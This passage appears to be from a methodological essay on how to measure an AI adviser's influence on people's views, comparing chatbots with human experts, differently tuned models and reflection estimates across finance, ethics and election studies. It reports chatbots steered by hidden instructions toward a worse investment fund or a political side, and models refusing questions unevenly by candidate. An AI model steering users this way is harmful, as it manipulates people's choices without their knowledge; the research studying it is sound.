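Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. A higher share with advice counts as help and a lower share as steering, so there is no need to estimate what people would choose on reflection. The chatbots shifted choices more than lay advisers did, both toward the better fund and away from it. Telling participants that the bank might profit from their choice did not significantly change the chatbot's influence.

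Comparing the chatbot with human advisers makes its steering look smaller than it was. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one was 28.5 percentage points lower than with no advice, but only 13.6 points lower than with lay advisers and 3.2 points lower than with professionals. A bank could truthfully say that its chatbot was hardly worse than human professionals, even though more than a quarter of its customers ended up with the worse fund because of it. The professionals in this experiment also had a reason to steer people, so comparing the chatbot with them subtracts their steering from the chatbot's.

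The figures for professionals are less certain than the rest because only 200 participants talked to one. Greubel and colleagues pooled the two chatbots and compared them with the professionals. They found no significant difference when the advice was bad, and only weak evidence of a difference when it was good.

Bad advice also harmed people who needed no help. Among participants who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice. The share was 70.5% when a lay adviser promoted the worse fund and about 48% when a chatbot did. An adviser can therefore strongly influence people who would have done well alone, and an experiment that includes only confused or undecided people would miss this effect.

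### Who counts as an expert on a moral question

On moral questions, people disagree even about who the experts are. Sokol suggests that doctors with ethical problems consult friends, colleagues, ethicists or an ethics committee. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used a panel of ethics experts made up of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Ruth could reasonably consult any of these people, and they would not all lead her to the same view. If a study is meant to inform a decision about replacing or supplementing human advice, the control should be the people users would actually ask, and the researchers should report who they were.

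Experts also disagree with each other. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 US physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The study also gave each dilemma to 12 AI models ten times, and the models' repeated answers were far more consistent than the physicians' votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. A model's answers also varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others.

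*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for everyday moral dilemmas. Models agreed with people when people agreed with each other, but missed much of the range of opinion when people disagreed.

If experts disagree, comparing the adviser with one of them mostly measures which expert the researcher happened to pick. A panel solves this, provided that the comparison uses its spread as well as its average. Chandak and colleagues did so in three steps:

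1. They used each physician's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.
2. They measured how far each physician's weights were from those of the rest of the panel.
3. They measured how far each model was from the whole panel, and flagged it if it was further away than 95% of the physicians.

Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the panel. When a second group of physicians was asked which values each option served, they often disagreed with the original labels. Using their labels changed many of the estimated weights, but the ranking of models by distance from the panel stayed largely the same.

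The measured rate of agreement also depends on how strictly a study scores it. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, which covers difficult breast cancer cases, models matched an expert panel's first choice 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with more than two options, they matched one of the panel's top two choices 77% to 89% of the time.

These studies compare what models and experts recommend, not how far they move anyone. The same approach could work for influence. Suppose each of ten ethicists talks to a randomly chosen group of people about eating meat, and that, compared with thinking alone, they shift their groups' average ratings by

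−6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 points.

The adviser's effect is 6. The difference between that and a single ethicist's effect could be anywhere from −1 to 12, depending on which ethicist the researcher chose. The difference from the panel's average of 0.5 is 5.5. The adviser's effect is within the panel's range, since one ethicist moved people further in the same direction.

Such a study needs large groups, because chance alone makes experts look different. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for a group of 30 people has a standard error of 3.7 points. Ten ethicists with identical influence could then produce a spread much like this one. With 400 people each, the standard error is 1 point. In the persuasion experiments, where everyone argued for an assigned side, the real differences between individuals had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points.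 Ethicists who are free to take either side probably differ much more.

### Ratings of ethical advice

Several studies have directly compared AI with a professional ethicist, usually Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. One is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). Scientific American, covering an early version of the paper, reported that 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

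Meincke and colleagues used 20 dilemmas from the same column. Without knowing who had written what, people preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57% of choices. The expert panel preferred it in 55.5%, but the panel was too small for this to be significant. In a further experiment with 642 people, some participants were asked whose advice they would like before seeing any, and 72.6% of them chose a human. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were named, compared with 46.3% of those who read them with the sources hidden.

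These studies measured how good the advice seemed, but not people's views of the dilemma before and after reading it, so they give no estimate of influence. How much a reader likes a reply may not match how much it changes their mind. Ratings also depend on beliefs about the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians who could not tell AI advice from expert advice gave higher ratings to advice they thought an expert had written. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels did not significantly affect how much people's views changed.

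*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) measures influence on moral judgements, but it compares the AI with a human majority rather than an expert. Its 165 participants judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against common moral norms. An AI that gave reasons swayed them about as much as the majority did. People often regret conforming to a majority, so showing that an AI has the same influence as a majority is a weaker defence of that influence than showing that it has the same influence as an ethicist.

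The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could ask people to rate a dilemma, give each person Appiah's reply, the AI's reply or an unrelated text, and then ask them to rate the dilemma again. The two replies may recommend different things, so the analysis should record the direction of each change in rating.

### Errors that repeat

A defender of AI advisers can point out that human experts steer people too. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research in which insurance agents working for commission recommended policies that were worse in every respect. Honest experts also have leanings. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in US healthcare spending better than patients' preferences do. If society tolerates this in human experts, it seems inconsistent to demand more of a chatbot.

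The usual reply is that experts err in different directions, while a model repeats the same error with all its users. Suppose 1,000 experts advise 100 people each, and each expert typically moves people 5 points too far one way or the other. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average view of the 100,000 people is off by about 0.16 points. If one model with a 5-point error advised them all, the average would be off by 5 points. A patient who doubts one doctor can also ask another, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer.

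A new version of a model can also change the advice for everyone at once, faster than any profession changes its views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two of OpenAI's models 1,000 times each on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2% of the time.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this kind of concern is often overstated. Their main subject is hiring, but two of their points carry over. Human errors are not independent, because people share a culture, biases and sources of information. In general, if n experts have a typical error of s and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

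s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With s = 5, n = 1,000 and a correlation of 0.3, the error is 2.7 points. This is far more than the 0.16 with no correlation, but about half the error of the single model. Whole professions have held the same mistaken moral views. In those cases the correlation was close to 1, and consulting more experts would not have helped.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system can combine many judgements. In their hiring simulations, one shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did better than firms that each relied on their own assessments. Similarly, an adviser that reported how a panel of ethicists divided on a question might avoid repeating one person's leaning, though its designers would still have to choose the panel. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm's bias may be easier to detect and correct than biases scattered across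 many decision-makers.

A weaker form of the reply still holds. A model's error does more collective damage than an equally large error by one expert. How much more depends on how much experts' errors overlap and how many people use the model. Diversity between models reduces the damage only if people use different ones. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the diversity of values among their 12 models and among the physicians, but each patient usually encounters only the one model that a hospital or app has chosen.

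For this reason, the number of users should affect how a researcher uses the panel. Falling within the experts' range may be good enough for an adviser that a few hundred patients will use, since it pushes none of them further than some ethicist on the panel would have. For an adviser with millions of users, the panel's average is a better comparison. If the ten ethicists shared the public equally, they would move its average rating by 0.5 points, while the adviser would move it by 6. With a margin of 2 points, the adviser would pass the test for the hospital and fail the one for the public.

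## Comparing with a differently tuned model

An AI adviser and an ethicist differ in speed, answer length, vocabulary and manner as well as in what they say about eating meat, so comparing them mixes the effects of all these differences. Two chatbots with the same interface and fluent style differ in far fewer ways. If one serves as the control for the other, most of the remaining differences come from tuning, meaning the later training and standing instructions a developer uses to shape a model's answers.

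Suppose a developer retrains Ruth's adviser. The old version would have taken her to 49 and the new one takes her to 50, so the retraining has an effect of 1 point. Measured against Ruth thinking alone, the new version's effect is still 6 points.

There are several controls of this kind:

| Control | What the comparison measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, told to be neutral | What a slant in the instructions adds | Any influence the neutral version has |
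| The same model, told to favour the other side | The distance between two slants | How far each version moves people |
| An earlier version | What changed between releases | Any influence both releases have |
| Another company's model | What switching products would change | Any influence both products have |
| A panel of models | How unusual the adviser is | Any influence the whole panel has |

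Even when two models share an interface, their answers may differ in length, because retraining may make an adviser wordier or lead it to include more facts. As in comparisons with human experts, researchers should equalise length only if they want to isolate the effect of what the adviser says, not if the comparison is meant to inform a release decision.

### How a shared lean disappears

A shared lean is a tendency common to two advisers. Call it c, and let a and b stand for what tuning adds to models A and B. Compared with thinking alone, A has an effect of c + a and B has an effect of c + b. Comparing A with B gives

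(c + a) − (c + b) = a − b.

The shared lean drops out, whatever its size. If a is 1 and b is 0, the result is always 1:

| Shared lean (c) | A compared with thinking alone | B compared with thinking alone | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −5 | −4 | −5 | +1 |

Both models make people more troubled by eating meat if their shared lean is +5, and more comfortable with it if the lean is −5. Even in the second case, A appears to make people more troubled when compared with B. If the margin is 2 points, an experiment that compares only A with B will find A's influence negligible in every case.

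Averaging over a panel does not recover the shared lean, because *c* still cancels. The result is *a* minus the average of what tuning adds to the other models.

A shared lean could come from similar training text, similar tuning methods, or a common habit of giving long, confident answers. It isn't necessarily a fault, since two advisers will also share a lean if both correct Ruth's mistake about hens.

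### A neutral model that moved people

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared slanted versions of a model with a neutral one. The 299 US participants, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans, talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions told the model to answer as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral citizen, and in every case to answer briefly and avoid naming its politics.

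Each participant discussed two obscure topics, one that conservatives usually favour and one that liberals usually favour. The conservative topic was either covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage, or a foreign policy that ignores other countries' interests. The liberal topic was either laws allowing more multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises trafficking in wildlife and plants.

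The table shows the change in people's support in log-odds. A positive number means a shift in the conservative direction, and the last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Topic and participants | Liberal compared with neutral | Conservative compared with neutral | Conservative compared with liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
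| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.98 |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.42 | 1.22 |

On the liberal topics, Fisher and colleagues found that the neutral version itself moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative version seems to have a large effect, since a coefficient of 1.44 multiplies the odds of a more conservative change by about 4.2. The liberal version seems to have no effect. Fisher and colleagues describe this result as a ceiling effect, in which the liberal version had little room to move people further.

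The neutral version's shift also makes the conservative version look stronger. Suppose that, compared with no conversation, the neutral version moved Democrats by −0.7 on the liberal topics. The liberal version's effect would then be −0.69 instead of 0.01, and the conservative version's would be 0.74 instead of 1.44. Two versions with effects of about equal size in opposite directions would thus have produced the same table. The last column would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the neutral version.

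The experiment had no arm without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of this shift the neutral version caused. Before the conversation, participants could answer that they did not know enough to say, but afterwards they had to take a side. Someone who had never heard of the Lacey Act might have backed a law against wildlife trafficking after reading any short description of it.

People may also tend to agree with any statement they see, and every statement in the experiment expressed support for something. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats who talked to the neutral version moved against the conservative topics. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people lacked cues from their parties on such obscure issues. A conservative might like the Lacey Act for its criminal penalties, for instance.

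### Chatbots for opposite sides

An experiment can avoid the need for a neutral model by comparing two models that argue for opposite sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.7. Similar experiments found gaps of 10.0 points before Canada's 2025 election and 9.9 points before Poland's.

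If the pro-Trump chatbot adds p points towards Trump and the pro-Harris chatbot adds q points towards Harris, the gap is

(c + p) − (c − q) = p + q.

The gap is the sum of the two chatbots' influences, so it does not show how much each contributed. A gap of 10 points could mean that each chatbot moved people by 5, or that one moved them by 10 and the other had no effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the US experiment, chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them, so most of the gap came from people talking to the opposing side's chatbot.

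Without a control arm, comparing answers from before and after the conversation can't separate the two chatbots' influences. The chatbots also encouraged their own side's supporters to vote and discouraged the other side's. Among Trump supporters, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points with the pro-Trump chatbot and 0.2 points with the pro-Harris one. This could mean that only the pro-Trump chatbot had an effect. But if answering the question a second time raised everyone's rating by 1.4 points, then the pro-Trump chatbot raised it by another 1.2 points and the pro-Harris chatbot lowered it by 1.2.

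The preference scale can hide a shared lean too. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu point out that a rating of 50 could mean equal support for both candidates, equal dislike or a lack of interest in either. If both chatbots made people think less of politicians in general, neither the gap nor the scale would show it. Rating each candidate separately would solve the problem with the scale.

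The two chatbots may also differ in more than the side they take. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of all the differences between their arguments and shouldn't be attributed to political direction alone.

In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues used two kinds of control. They asked 501 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and chose the comparison according to how strongly each person already felt:

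| Participants | Comparison | Difference in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | Chatbot arguing for "yes" and control chatbot | +14.8 |
| Strong supporters | Chatbot arguing for "no" and control chatbot | −5.6 |
| Everyone else | Chatbots arguing for "yes" and "no" | 22.7 |

The figure for people without strong views combines two chatbots' influence, while the other figures each measure one chatbot's, so it doesn't show that this group was the most persuadable. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved this group by about 11 points, which is less than the movement among strong opponents.

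An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), tested two opposed writing assistants and included a group with no assistant. The 1,506 participants each wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, and those with an assistant saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that favoured one side or the other. The assistants affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. With the unassisted group as a baseline, researchers can measure each version's influence separately, including any lean the two share.

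A developer's instructions may also weaken during a conversation. When testing their assistant, Jakesch and colleagues found that a single hidden instruction was not enough, because the model began to follow the writer's opinion if the writer argued strongly for the other side. They had to repeat the instruction throughout the text. Otherwise, the two versions of the assistant would have become more alike when used by people who disagreed with them.

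In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) applied the opposed design to a moral question. Participants read advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and those who read advice in favour found the sacrifice more acceptable than those who read advice against it. This difference shows that the direction of moral advice matters, but not how far either group's views were from what they would have been without advice.

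### Several companies' models

Models from different companies can lean the same way without anyone intending it. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. In the study, 695 voters had five exchanges about the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote their own thoughts instead. Everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task.

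| Model | Movement towards Biden compared with writing alone | Compared with the average of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | +0.7 |

All three models moved people significantly compared with writing alone. The margin of error in the last column is roughly 1.2 points, so none of the models differs detectably from the other two. Each company could truthfully report that its model had about as much influence as its rivals' without mentioning the average movement of 1.9 points towards Biden.

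The evidence for the shared lean has two weaknesses. The researchers told the models to give their own subjective thoughts in every reply, so ordinary chatbots might have less influence. They also recruited most of the writing group on different days from the chatbot groups. Adjusting for each person's starting view reduces this second problem, but only the comparisons among the three models are fully randomized.

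A larger panel would probably not have helped. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models to choose between Biden and Trump 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him 74 and 84 times.

Comparing a model with its untuned version measures only the part of its lean that tuning added. The researchers asked three models about the candidates' policies, before and after the companies tuned them to follow instructions, and scored how positive the answers were. On neutral questions, the gap in favour of Biden was 0.127 before tuning and 0.184 after. Comparing the two versions would capture only the 0.057 difference, less than a third of the gap after tuning. These figures describe the models' answers, and the models' influence on people may follow a different pattern.

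Comparing models from different companies requires large samples because the differences are often small. In the Canadian experiment, the gap between the chatbots for rival candidates was 2.4 points smaller with Llama than with GPT. The interval for that difference ran from 8.5 points smaller to 3.7 points larger, so either model could have been more persuasive.

Researchers should also decide whether to tell participants which company's model they are using. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade people less when they seem politically biased. An experiment that names the products therefore measures the effects of their reputations as well as their answers. Naming them is appropriate for predicting what would happen if people switched products, but not for isolating the effect of tuning.

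### Checking that a neutral model is neutral

A questionnaire is a weak test of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues gave their three versions the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 political statements. The neutral version scored in the centre and declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, but it still shifted participants' views in the experiment. The conservative version declined 6% and the liberal version none.

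One reason may be that the model avoided stating a view when the questionnaire asked for its opinion, but participants mostly asked for explanations. When discussing the obscure topics, about 81% of them began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

An adviser can refuse to take sides and still influence people in several ways:

- It chooses what to mention. An answer about meat that covers nutrition and tradition but not slaughter favours one side without stating a view.
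- It can refuse unevenly. The 18 models tested by Potter and colleagues declined 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's.
- It can make a question seem evenly balanced. If Ruth would have reached 80 on reflection, an answer that gives both sides equal weight may leave her at 50.
- It teaches people things they did not know, and the facts may favour one side.

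A better check uses the questions that participants actually ask. Researchers can swap the sides in each question and compare the answers for refusals, length and tone, then have people from both sides rate complete conversations. A model can do some of this rating, but its ratings also need checking. When Potter and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a rater, it often scored support for Biden as support for Trump.

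Even a good test of a model's answers does not measure its influence. Llama 3 expressed the strongest support for Biden in its conversations and GPT-4 the weakest, yet GPT-4 had the largest estimated effect on voters. The differences in effect could be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that a more neutral-sounding model has less influence. Some Trump supporters became less committed after talking to a model they considered unbiased.

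The most direct check is to compare the neutral version with thinking alone or an unrelated chat, and see whether the whole interval for its effect fits within the margin for people who start on either side. Jakesch's and Potter's experiments both had an arm without an assistant, but neither had a neutral version to test this way.

Such a test takes many participants. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and the margin is 2, each arm needs about 770 people for the interval to fit within the margin, even if the estimated effect is exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, each arm needs about 2,100 people. Fisher's neutral arm had 111 people. A developer that cannot run a test that large should describe its control as "the version told to be neutral" rather than "neutral".

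### Choosing between releases and finding causes

A differently tuned model is the right control when the decision is about the tuning. A developer choosing between two releases should randomly assign users to them over the same period, use the same questions for both, and decide in advance how large a difference in influence would matter. Keeping one old version as a permanent reference also helps, because small changes can add up over many releases.

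This control is also useful for finding the cause of a known shift. Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the rival candidates' chatbots then fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland, so facts and evidence, or what looked like them, accounted for much of the persuasion. A lean shared by the versions with and without the instruction doesn't distort this comparison, which measures only what the instruction changed.

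Fisher and colleagues asked participants to act as mayors and divide a budget with advice from a chatbot. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. For example, the conservative version talked more about security. The difference in emphasis plausibly caused the shifts, but proving this would require varying the emphasis at random.

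Two versions of a model can differ little in influence whether each has a large effect or almost none. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message from an AI. This suggests that customisation adds little, but the messages themselves may still have had a substantial effect. Averaging can also hide a difference. In the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, the persuasive prompts argued for randomly chosen sides, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

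A differently tuned model is most misleading as a control when someone uses it to argue that a popular adviser has little influence, since a lean that the adviser shares with its rivals could still be moving public opinion. Adding a third group that thinks alone or has an unrelated chat would let the experiment measure each adviser's whole effect, including that of a shared lean. With 900 participants, going from two groups of 450 to three of 300 widens the margin of error for the difference between the two advisers by about 22%.

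## Comparing with what the person would conclude after careful reflection

Ruth's adviser left her 6 points above where she would have ended up alone and 1 point above where an ethicist would have left her, but neither figure measures whether the adviser helped her or steered her. To judge this, a researcher needs a reflection estimate, which is an estimate of where Ruth would end up if she had the relevant facts, heard the best arguments on each side and took enough time to weigh them.

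This standard is Ruth's own, because her reflection starts from what she cares about. Two people can therefore have different reflection estimates for the same question, and neither estimate has to be morally right. Someone with cruel values, for example, may reflect carefully and stay cruel. A researcher who is sure of the truth about eating meat could instead measure how far people's views are from that truth, but the experiment would then mostly test whether the adviser agrees with the researcher.

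Like the all-knowing user whom Carroll, Dragan and colleagues imagined for recommender systems, the fully reflective Ruth doesn't exist. Researchers can estimate her view in four ways:

- let people reflect under good conditions and record what they conclude
- predict it statistically from the views of well-informed people
- ask people later whether they endorse the way their view changed
- have an AI system simulate the person's reflection

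### Letting people reflect

Deliberative polling is the most developed version of this approach. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe its goal as narrowing the gap between the public's actual opinions and the ones it would hold if well informed. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together for a few days and survey them again at the end. In between, participants read briefings that give the arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other.

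Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report the results of America in One Room, which gathered 526 registered US voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but had no briefings or organised discussions. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties were sharply divided on 26 of them, including these:

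| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

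The control group's views hardly changed. Among the deliberators, the two parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. On refugees, the Republican average fell by the equivalent of 23 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive AI systems in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an effect of about 16 points. The two studies covered different countries and issues, and views on refugees were among those that changed most. Still, the comparison shows that a process designed to be fair to both sides can produce a very large shift.

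Discussion seems to be essential. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier deliberative polls tested the components separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau found that asking people in the UK to give reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues had very limited effects on how stable, consistent or polarised those opinions were. A balanced leaflet or a box for writing reasons is therefore a poor substitute for the weekend of deliberation.

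If discussion causes most of the change, though, some of that change may come from participants wanting to get along with a dozen strangers. The organisers tried to limit this by keeping the questionnaires confidential and holding no votes. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The control group was also an imperfect match. Its members were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school, and their initial views on the 26 proposals were slightly more conservative.

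The estimate also depends on when researchers ask. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined answers to the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and followed the participants for more than a year.

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
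| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had gone after ten months, and the effect on policy views compared with the control group seems to have disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this is no problem for consulting the public, because what matters is what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a government that wants a recommendation, but less clearly right for Ruth, who has to live with her view. If she reverts because she has forgotten the arguments, her view at the end of the weekend is the better estimate of what she would conclude after careful reflection, but if the arguments turned out to matter less to her once she was home, her later view is better. We can't tell from the scores alone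 which of these happened.

Judging whether the adviser helped Ruth also requires an estimate of what she would conclude, but a deliberative poll shows how people like her change their views on average. A researcher can run the deliberation with other people and predict Ruth's view from those who resemble her, with a range wide enough to cover how much such people differ. Having Ruth herself deliberate after using the adviser wouldn't solve the problem, because the adviser may influence what she concludes.

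A cheaper variant replaces the group with a chatbot. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses an AI "reflection partner" that helps people examine their view on a policy before they join a discussion. Its instructions are to help them state their main reason, separate what they know from what they assume, and understand opposing views, without persuading them or teaching the correct answer. Such a partner could take each participant through the same steps, but its choice of questions can still favour one side, as any adviser's can.

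### Predicting the view of a fully informed person

The statistical method needs only a survey that records people's opinions and backgrounds and tests their knowledge. The researcher fits an equation such as

view = a + bx + ck + dkx.

Here k is a person's score on the knowledge questions, from 0 (none right) to 1 (all right), x is a background characteristic, and a, b, c and d are the numbers that best fit the data. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary with background. Real models include many characteristics, such as age, income and religion. The researcher then sets k to 1 for everyone, keeps each person's background the same, and treats the prediction as that person's fully informed view.

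Suppose a survey about eating meat gives a = 30, b = 2, c = 10 and d = 6, and that x is 1 for people who live in cities and 0 for everyone else. Ruth lives in a city and gets half the questions right:

- Predicted view now: 30 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 40
- Predicted view at full knowledge: 30 + 2 + 10 + 6 = 48

Her reflection estimate by this method is 48. A villager with the same score would go from 35 to 40.

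*Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) applied this approach to US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Individual voters' chances of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed prediction by about 10 percentage points on average. Some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters. In *The Irrational Electorate* (The Wilson Quarterly), Bartels describes actual choices as about halfway between fully informed ones and coin flips. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied the approach to policy questions in surveys from 1988 and 1992, and concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because knowledge is low and unevenly spread.

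The method's main weakness is that people's knowledge isn't randomly assigned. People who know a lot about farming may be more curious, more patient or fonder of animals, and those traits may explain their views. In the example, city dwellers with full knowledge rate eating meat 16 points higher than city dwellers with none. If learning accounts for only 4 of those points and unmeasured traits for the other 12, teaching Ruth everything in the quiz would move her from 40 to 42, not 48. Adding more background characteristics to the model helps only if they capture the right traits. As a check, the researcher can replace the knowledge score with something irrelevant, such as the number of adults in the household. If that also appears to shift people's views, the model is picking up patterns unrelated to information.

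Learning may not affect everyone in the same way. In *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, Panish (2025) found that among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information had less stable and less consistent opinions, mainly on technical issues. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum assumes that everyone would absorb it as well as the people who already have it.

Moral questions also make it hard to decide what to put in the quiz. Political surveys can ask which party controls the Senate. For Ruth, the relevant knowledge might include how farms treat animals, how nutritious a vegetarian diet is and what philosophers have argued, and the choice of questions will affect the result. Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes an even more demanding definition of informed preferences by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. It includes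 the hindsight people would have if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it, which no quiz can measure.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both the statistical method and deliberative polling to the same respondents. With either method, political awareness had a strong effect on people's preferences across a range of policies. This supports the idea that people would think differently if they were better informed. It doesn't show that either method can find the right number for an individual, which judging an adviser requires.

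### Asking people later whether they endorse the change

Ruth could also judge the adviser's influence herself. A few weeks after the consultation, the researcher shows her both ratings and the transcript, explains any hidden instructions the adviser had, and tells her how much it typically changes people's views. She then hears the strongest case against her new view, gives another rating, and says whether she is glad her view changed.

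This has two advantages over a prediction based on people like her. It concerns her own case, and it lets her object to how the adviser influenced her as well as to the result. If the adviser misled her about slaughterhouses, she can reject the change even if she still agrees with the conclusion.

But an influence can itself cause the person to endorse it. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would say afterwards that he was glad to have learned the truth. Much weaker influences may have a similar effect. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals when asked to explain their answers, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People may therefore easily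 endorse a view that an adviser gave them.

Rejection can mislead too. Ruth might go back to her old view because she resents having been influenced, even though the adviser's arguments were good. She might also have drifted back before anyone asks her. In the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of the AI's effect had faded within months, so people asked late would be judging a change that had mostly disappeared.

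A better design randomly assigns people to one of two advisers that argue for opposite sides, then later gives everyone the same explanation and two-sided set of arguments. Suppose the groups average 55 and 33 after the consultation, and 80% of each group endorse their new view. Because the groups started out alike, these equal endorsement rates are weak evidence about which adviser helped. The groups' ratings after reflection are more informative. If the gap shrinks from 22 points to 3, reflection has removed most of the influence, and the rating the groups converge on is a reasonable reflection estimate. If the gap stays at 20, either the reflection was too weak to undo the influence or people like Ruth could settle on more than one view.

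### Simulating the person's reflection

Simulation takes by far the least time and money. The researcher gives an AI system a description of Ruth, her current view and the arguments on both sides, and asks what she would conclude. By repeating this many times with different arguments, the researcher could produce a range of predicted conclusions for each participant in an afternoon.

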